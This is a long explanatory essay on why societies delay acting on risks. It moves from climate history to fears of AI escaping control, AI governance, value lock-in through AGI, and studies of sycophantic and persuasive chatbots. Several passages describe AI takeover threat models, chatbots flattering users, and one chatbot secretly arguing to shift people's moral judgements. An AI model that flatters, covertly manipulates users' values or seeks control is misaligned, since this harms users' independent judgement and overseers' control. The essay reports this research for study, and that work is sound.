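The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. He was mainly trying to explain the ice ages, and he later wrote that a warmer climate might be pleasant. At the rate people then burned coal, doubling would have taken thousands of years, so it would be unfair to measure the delay in responding from 1896. In 1965 scientific advisers told US President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide might change the climate noticeably by 2000,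 and in 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that a doubling would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming.

The warnings reached the public in 1988. That June, during a drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent sure the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. Days later, a conference in Toronto proposed cutting emissions by a fifth by 2005. The share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from 39 per cent in 1986 to 58 in 1988 and 74 in 1990, according to *Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming* (Nisbet and Myers, 2007).

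In 1992 more than 150 countries signed a treaty in Rio de Janeiro that aimed to prevent dangerous warming but set no binding limits on emissions. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it.

Fossil fuel emissions are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects a fall of 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but part of the fall is probably a short-term response to the conflict with Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. Emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use rose by more than fossil emissions fell. The total, 43.3 billion tonnes, will be the highest of any year, as Katz-Rosene points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026). The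 remaining budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C is 150 billion tonnes, which will last about three and a half years at the current rate.

Later action would still matter if the world missed the 1.5°C limit, because every further tonne emitted adds to the damage. Growth in total emissions has also slowed, to 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before.

### Whether ignorance caused the delay

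Public ignorance can explain some of the delay before 1988 but much less of the delay since. In the 125-country survey by Andre and colleagues, 89 per cent of people wanted their government to do more about global warming, though people underestimated their compatriots' willingness to pay to fight it. Americans are more divided. In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

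Industry encouraged the doubters. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that the oil company's own scientists had forecast warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company stressed uncertainty in public. This resembles the tobacco companies' campaign, except that almost everyone used fossil fuels and whole economies depended on them.

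People who accept the science of climate change can still refuse to pay to address it. Voters in Washington State, most of whom support Democrats, rejected a charge on carbon emissions in 2016 and another in 2018.

Coordination between countries is a separate obstacle, and persuasion alone can't remove it. Suppose each of 100 identical countries can pay 10 to cut its emissions, and each country's cut prevents 50 worth of damage, spread evenly across all 100. A country that acts alone pays 10 and gets back 0.5. If all 100 act, each pays 10 and avoids 50 in damage. Even if everyone understood this, each government would still do better by leaving the cuts to the others. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that bound rich countries to cut emissions but not poorer ones.

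Cheaper technology has helped with both cost and coordination, because a country that saves money by building solar farms doesn't need to wait for its neighbours. The cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. According to the Global Carbon Project, half of the emissions the world now avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles are avoided in China, where no electorate voted for the change.

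Opinion still mattered, because a convinced minority had created a market for the technology, which helped to make it cheap. The German Greens won only 6.7 per cent of the vote in 1998, but they entered a coalition government and helped to pass a law in 2000 that guaranteed high prices for renewable electricity. Manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and costs fell. If people had been better informed in 1988, the world would probably have acted somewhat sooner. But we can't neatly separate the delay caused by ignorance from the delay caused by cost, vested interests and coordination problems, because the companies that stood to lose also paid to create some of the ignorance.

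### Fear of losing control of machines

The worry that machines might escape human control is as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might act faster than people could understand what it was doing, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

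For decades, few researchers worked on the problem. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wider audience. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Two months later the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, joined many prominent researchers in stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers that year for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

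By September 2026, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace of development, all within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

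Such deadlines are forecasts, and forecasts about AI have a poor record. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine he described before 2000. But researchers have also brought their estimates forward. Those surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. A government therefore can't be sure whether it has months or decades.

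### Wide concern, low priority

Ordinary people quickly became worried about AI. Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about it rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT became popular. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

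On these figures, AI would start below the bottom row of the table, with a majority already convinced. But "too fast" can refer to jobs, schools or electricity bills as well as to loss of control, and respondents can agree that people should control AI without giving anything up. The poll did not show how many Americans would accept slower growth or worse medicines for more safety.

Voters do not put AI first either. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that their leading priorities before the November 2026 midterm elections were the economy, health care and the war with Iran. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that half of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", and half said the same of health care. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a survey in which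 living costs ranked well ahead of AI, and another in which 72 per cent of people opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Politicians may therefore hear more from voters about data centres than about loss of control. Labow's report also found that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

Other countries may not share Americans' attitude toward AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although people in Western countries worry a lot.

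Governments have mostly responded with meetings and voluntary promises. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where a scientific panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with the technology, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

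On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he leaves office at the end of December. He wants countries to finish the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

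A year is short but not absurd, since governments negotiated the text of the 1992 climate treaty in about fifteen months. They finished that quickly partly by leaving out binding limits on emissions. The European Union has had its own AI law since 2024, but no international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system a company may build.

### Teaching the public or persuading a few

One response is to start teaching people early, so that more of them are ready when the decision comes. Schools alone are too slow, since ten years after a new lesson was introduced, only 12 per cent of voters would have had it. But some of what children learn reaches their parents. In *Children Can Foster Climate Change Concern among Their Parents* (2019), Danielle Lawson and colleagues tested climate lessons for pupils aged about 10 to 14 in North Carolina. The pupils' parents also became more concerned about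 climate change, especially fathers and conservatives. Writers can also address adults directly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask the general public to support an international halt to the most advanced AI research.

Some people who work on AI safety dislike mass campaigns. They think a movement that grows through slogans will make worse decisions because many of its members won't understand the problem. Others reply that these members vote, give money and can hold politicians to their promises, and that a campaign may reach a talented student who would otherwise never have heard of the problem. Climate change gives some support to both sides, because campaigners won attention quickly and then lost many Republicans. AI has not divided the parties as sharply. In Labow's figures, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans think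 AI is developing too fast, but similar shares of both want the government to make human control a priority. Campaigners could lose that shared support if they tie the cause to one party.

Persuading a few officials and experts can be much faster than changing public opinion. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, they did. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the next February to agree on precautions, and the US government issued rules for the research it funded in 1976. Hardly any voters had an opinion on the subject. But three conditions held then that don't hold for AI: only a small number of laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and few companies yet had money at stake.

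Agreements among a few people are also easy to reverse. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to share the results of safety tests with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The experts may have interests of their own. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what companies gain from such warnings when they also want to shape the rules. A strict licensing system, for example, could protect large companies from smaller competitors. This is a reason for governments to get advice from people who don't sell AI. It doesn't make the warnings false, and independent researchers had given similar ones for years.

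### Institutions and plans for a crisis

Institutions can act on a problem even if most voters rarely think about it. Few passengers, for example, understand how regulators certify an aircraft. Guterres cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because governments hold the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, proposed making the right to cut off access to an AI model in an emergency a condition of buying it, which even a small country might attempt.

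Encouragingly, people can accept an existing policy that they might not have voted to introduce, as they did with the end of hanging in Britain. Voters in Washington State twice rejected a charge on carbon emissions, but the legislature passed a system of tradable emission permits in 2021. Opponents forced a vote on repeal in 2024, and about 62 per cent of voters chose to keep the system. Some probably liked the projects it paid for, and others may have got used to it.

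But creating such an institution takes political support, and opponents can dismantle it later. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires governments to set limits on emissions about twelve years ahead, with advice from an independent committee. It passed with hardly any votes against, yet in 2025 the leader of the Conservative Party promised to repeal it. An institution that needs little public agreement can also do great harm if its purpose is wrong. The officials who ordered sterilisations in the United States, for example, had the support of laws and expert opinion.

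Advocates who can't get a law passed now can draft one and wait. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Senator Estes Kefauver, for example, had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and by early 1962 his bill to regulate it was in trouble. Then Americans learned how narrowly they had escaped thalidomide, and within months Congress passed a revised bill without a vote against it. Although the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous, the law required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked, because a plan for testing drugs already existed.

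Crises help whoever has a plan ready, even if the plan is bad. Crises may also come too late. Climate change has produced many floods and heatwaves but no single event that settled the argument, and by the time the damage is obvious, much of it will be irreversible. With AI, a small accident might alarm governments into acting, but if the first serious accident is one that nobody can recover from, having a plan ready won't help.

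### Buying time

Slowing a technology down could help every other response. Halving carbon emissions would make the remaining budget for 1.5°C last about seven years instead of three and a half. How much a delay helps persuasion depends on how many people are already convinced. In the slow Bass case, between years ten and fifteen, support would rise from 1.7 to 3.4 per cent for an idea that started with no supporters, but from 54 to 66 per cent for one that started at 30 per cent.

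Amodei has proposed a series of international agreements on AI, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes in order of difficulty. The most feasible would ban narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release. A still harder one would set a speed limit on systems that can build improved versions of themselves. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. Anthropic has also committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

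Slowing AI development faces much the same obstacles as limiting climate change. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, and Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. A country would also need a way to check that its rivals were keeping to a limit. Power stations are hard to hide, but a more efficient training method is easier to conceal because it is software.

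A pause in AI development could be wasted, as the Royal Navy wasted decades after Lind's scurvy trial, if nobody agreed beforehand what the pause was for.

### When the answer itself may take decades

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI safety for many years, thinks even people who take the risks seriously have underestimated how long the problems will take to solve. Some of them are philosophical. Knowing how to treat AI systems may require understanding consciousness. Protecting people from AI-powered manipulation may require metaphilosophy, the study of what makes philosophical reasoning good or bad, because otherwise nobody could reliably tell a sound argument from a merely clever one. Judging by related fields such as metaethics, Dai thinks this could take several decades at least. He concludes that without a pause of that length, one or more of these problems will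 probably remain unsolved when the decisions have to be made.

Dai also doubts that moral change usually comes from reflection. He thinks a small group becomes convinced, often by poor arguments, and then spreads its view through social pressure and control over what children learn. People who admit uncertainty are less willing to use such methods, so their views stay rare. The history of abolition is less bleak. The Quaker reformers did pressure their own members, but their argument about stealing people was good and still persuaded strangers a century later.

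Some researchers hope that theoretical computer science can restate old philosophical questions in a solvable form, though critics suspect that the restated questions leave out what made the originals matter. AI systems might do some of the philosophy themselves, but philosophers have no equivalent of a laboratory test to catch a persuasive mistake. Others accept Dai's diagnosis but doubt the remedy, either because governments would never agree to such a long pause or because a few decades might not be enough for questions that have lasted for centuries.

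The fast changes in norms on footbinding and same-sex marriage offer some hope, but they spread answers that some people already had. If nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer, persuading people faster would only spread a guess.

People can adopt a norm of waiting before they agree on why the thing they are putting off might be wrong. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. By the following January, 19 European countries had signed an agreement banning the cloning of human beings, while philosophers were still arguing about what the objection was. But hardly anyone stood to lose money from that ban, and no army wanted human clones.

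## Decisions that fix values for later generations

If a ban on human cloning turns out to be a mistake, a later parliament can repeal it, but other decisions might be impossible to undo. Some could cause value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot revise it. Past moral errors are a reason to avoid such decisions. Earlier generations confidently held moral views that nearly everyone now finds abhorrent, and we are probably making similar mistakes. Correcting such views has taken generations, and lock-in could make our own errors permanent.

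### The argument from past moral error

Past societies made terrible moral errors, and present ones are probably making some too, even if they have corrected many. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams points out that a society can go badly wrong on many separate subjects, such as animals, prisons, foreigners or people not yet born. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right about each of fifteen subjects, it would have only about a 21 per cent chance of being right about all of them. These numbers are invented, and a society that reasons well about one subject may reason well about the others, which would improve its chances.

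Correction can be quick, as the end of footbinding shows. But campaigners against British slavery and for women's votes took decades to succeed, even after they had organised.

A harder problem for the argument is that later views may differ from earlier ones without being better, since each generation judges its ancestors by its own standards. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this problem in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. They give several explanations for the spread of liberal values that don't require those values to be right. Liberal countries may have won the most important wars. Industrial economies may favour liberal societies, in which case the trend could stop once machines do most of the work. Or governments may have conformed with each other to make peace and trade easier.

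Moral change can also look like decline. Factory farming, for example, did not exist in 1900. Someone who wants to maximize total happiness might regret the shift to small families, since Forethought calculates that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

Some changes can be defended on better grounds than their popularity. Defenders of slavery relied on false claims about Black people, which anyone can check without assuming modern values. But if change does not reliably bring improvement, leaving values open to revision also puts good ones at risk. A country that has abolished slavery has good reason to make it hard to bring back. Past errors are therefore a stronger reason to protect the means of finding errors, such as free speech and fair elections, than to leave every value open to revision.

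### Constitutions

Lawmakers have long tried to fix values in constitutions. Amending the US Constitution usually requires the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Its drafters also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred anyone from amending that clause until then. In March 1861, with Southern states already seceding, Congress approved an amendment to stop the federal government from ever abolishing slavery within a state. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Germany's 1949 constitution uses a similar restriction for a better cause, forbidding any amendment that would weaken its protection of human dignity.

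Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that a national constitution typically lasts about 19 years. The people who wrote it die, their successors interpret it differently, and wars and coups end it.

### What advanced AI could change

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could remove these limits by giving rulers more control over the future and reducing the disruptions that upset their plans.

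Much of that control would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A government could build an AGI whose goal was to enforce a particular constitution, put it in charge of robot police and soldiers, and store copies in many places. Whenever later systems had to interpret the constitution, the government could reload the original AGI to check their interpretation, as if the Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he meant. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such institutions could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

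Control could also work through individual minds. Rulers who never died would not have to hand power to successors with other values. Whoever designed new minds, most of which Forethought expects to be AIs, could choose what those minds cared about. A dictator might not need to watch a population designed to be loyal. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to become incapable of doubt.

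Disruption would decline for other reasons. Once inventors had discovered nearly everything, new technology would no longer unsettle the people in power. A world government would have no foreign rivals. And if defence became much easier than attack, as it might between distant star systems, whoever first settled a territory could keep it indefinitely.

Rulers would not need all this at the start. They might secure their power for 10 years, then use that time to secure it for another 20, and then another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power keeps shrinking. If a regime has a 10 per cent risk of falling in each period, however long the period, it has about a one-in-three chance of surviving ten of them and will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never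 falling.

MacAskill thinks events of this kind are fairly likely within our lifetimes. He cites forecasters who gave AGI a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045, and expects that even a small lead in developing it could grow into a decisive advantage for one country or alliance. People in power have often tried to entrench their values, and he sees no reason they would stop once it becomes easier. He estimates that the variance in how good the long-term future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

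That figure is his personal judgement, and several steps behind it are doubtful. An AGI would have to keep the goal its makers intended through centuries of copying and retraining, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Storing a constitution perfectly would not settle what it meant in cases its drafters never imagined, such as whether a digital mind can vote. Several well-armed countries might also keep each other in check. A population that lived for centuries might still change its moral views. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations, as Planck thought scientific progress did, but changes of mind among adults contributed more than generational replacement to the rise in American acceptance of same-sex relationships.

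### Following and predicting moral change

Values could also become entrenched without a dictator if people relied on advice from AI systems that kept repeating the views of the time. To prevent this, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to train AI systems to keep up with moral change or even anticipate it.

Researchers collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws and other writing from 1221 to 2022. They further trained a small and a large version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on the texts of each of nine centuries, which gave them 18 models to stand in for people of those centuries. They measured each model's values on 19 scales, using about 5,100 questions.

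They then set three tasks. In the first, an AI system learned in turn from each century's stand-in and had to match that stand-in's values. In the second, it had to come close to the values of later centuries. In the third, the stand-in also learned from the AI, and the score depended on how close the stand-in came to the values of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues compared systems that only retrained on each century's preferences with systems that also projected those preferences forward. Projection brought little benefit. The best scores on the first task were 7.03 with retraining alone and 6.95 with projection. The corresponding scores were 31.7 and 31.3 on the second task, and 38.6 and 39.0 on the third. The researchers described these results as exploratory.

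The stand-ins were also a weak substitute for real historical people. Llama 3 had been trained on modern text before any medieval writing, so even the thirteenth-century model had already been exposed to later ideas. The texts were almost all in English, and tests suggested that the models reflected historical trends only to a limited degree. More fundamentally, the scores rewarded agreement with later opinion, whether or not that opinion was better. A system that projected American opinion forward from 1920 might well have recommended more compulsory sterilisation.

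### Whether AI systems entrench their users' views

Some of the same researchers then asked whether chatbots and their users could lock each other into false beliefs. In the model that Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) present in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate some quantity. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly contains their own earlier view. If λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, the group becomes certain of something false whenever

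(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But an AI that averaged its 100 users' views would give each user a weight of 0.01, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of this loop in about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. The trend in diversity turned downward at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version. But over the whole period, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The measure also reflects what people wrote about, which may change even if their beliefs don't.

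Experiments can test the effect on individuals more directly. Most concern sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tended to guess something narrower, such as numbers rising by two. Of those who got further examples from an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those whose examples had nothing to do with their guess. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident. An example chosen to fit a guess looks like confirmation but can't show that the guess is too narrow.

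A larger experiment with more varied questions found that chatbots reduced disagreement instead of entrenching it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including sharing money with a stranger and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected chatbots to push people apart. A chatbot made deliberately more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not push them apart.

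The two results are compatible if chatbots entrench views when they only echo the user and loosen them when they add information. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts. Political views may be more sensitive to flattery. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 3,285 people that sycophantic chatbots made views on subjects such as gun control more extreme. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, that effect came from chatbots instructed to be sycophantic, and standard chatbots did not have it.

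Chatbots can also change people's moral judgements when instructed to do so. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative, with a chatbot that secretly argued against their initial rating. People who had judged an act harshly lowered their ratings from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and the ratings were still lower two weeks later. Extreme first answers tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion. The researchers report that they ruled this out, but a larger experiment that randomised the direction of persuasion would be more convincing. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, another 2026 study, describes the shift it found in people's value priorities as temporary.

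None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what years of advice from a personal assistant would do. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, explore this with equations. In their model, a person's values adapt to changing conditions at rate w, while an assistant pulls them back towards its picture of the person's past values with strength α. The assistant updates that picture at rate λ. If conditions change steadily, the person trails behind by

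(α + λ) ÷ (λw)

time steps. With their standard values of 0.05 for w and 0.1 for λ, a person without an assistant is 20 steps behind. An assistant with an α of 0.1 doubles the delay to 40. If it updates five times as fast, the delay falls to 24. These numbers come from assumptions, and no human data went into them. The model also treats adapting to new conditions as success, so an assistant that helped someone resist a new prejudice would count as a failure.

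### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a way to avoid premature decisions. Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from catastrophes that could destroy its future. It would then enter what he and MacAskill call the long reflection, a period of perhaps centuries in which people would deliberate about what future to aim for while ordinary life continued. They would not have to settle every moral question, but they would need to be confident about each irreversible step before taking it.

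Somebody would have to stop a country or company from taking such a step while everyone else was still thinking. An authority strong enough to do that could impose its own values. MacAskill acknowledges in *What We Owe the Future* that, paradoxically, preventing the lock-in of values may require locking in some institutions. Political upheaval could also cut this period of reflection short. If an upheaval like China's Cultural Revolution broke out while the world was refraining from building an AGI, the new leaders might rush to build one that would make their values permanent.

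Waiting can also do harm. About 60 million people die every year, and some of them might have lived if medicine had advanced faster. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, reducing the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. A seriously ill person has good reason to weigh the delay differently. Ord's proposal would not stop medical research, so the harm depends on how many useful but irreversible technologies people would have to postpone.

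Deliberation might not lead to agreement either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that even if nothing had been locked in and everyone had superintelligent advisers, most people probably wouldn't discover the right values and act on them. People agree today about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. With far more powerful technology, small differences in values could lead to very different outcomes. Someone who wanted to maximise pleasure, for example, would build a very different world from someone who wanted to satisfy people's preferences.

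People could also ignore their advisers. If objective moral truths exist, they may be so strange that few people would want to act on them. If none exist, people who start with different values have little reason to end up agreeing. Great wealth might not make people generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

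This pessimism relies on a companion essay's premise that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one. If many different futures would be nearly as good as the best one, people would not need to agree so exactly. They could also bargain. One group might shape our own galaxy by its values and leave other galaxies to a group with different values, and both might get most of what they wanted. Reflection could therefore be worthwhile even without full agreement, because it would give people time to correct factual mistakes and find such compromises.

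### Keeping decisions open to revision

In a 1789 letter to Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the dead had no right to bind the living. He based the figure on mortality tables, from which he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years. Madison replied that this would cause turmoil each time the laws ran out, and that later generations benefit from some of the debts they inherit.

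Legislators have applied the idea more selectively through sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless they renew it. The British act that stopped the hanging of murderers in 1965 would have lapsed after five years, but Parliament made it permanent in 1969. The trial period let doubtful members support a change they could still reverse. But renewal can become routine, as when the US Congress repeatedly extended the temporary surveillance powers it introduced in 2001. A law can also lapse because its supporters cannot assemble a new majority, as the US ban on assault weapons did in 2004.

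Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. A 1991 agreement banning mining in Antarctica already does something similar, since from 2048 any of the main treaty members can call a conference to review how it is working. Governments could sign a 20-year agreement on AI or on claims to territory in space more readily than a permanent one, because a country that regretted it would only have to wait for it to expire. But an expiry date gives no protection if one party has by then become strong enough to ignore everyone else.

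Some countries have appointed officials to speak for future people. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. Israel and Hungary created stronger offices, but both lost them within a few years, and future people can't vote to defend such offices.

Asking someone to play the part of a future person can change a decision. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had small groups in Japan choose between taking more money and leaving more for the groups that followed. When one member had to speak for those later groups, 60 per cent of groups chose to leave more, compared with 28 per cent of groups without such a member.

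In real decisions, representatives also have to guess what later generations will want. In 1866 John Stuart Mill urged Parliament to pay off the national debt for the sake of posterity, because he feared that Britain would run out of coal. Britain has since closed its last coal-fired power station, and people there now worry about how much coal Mill's generation burned.
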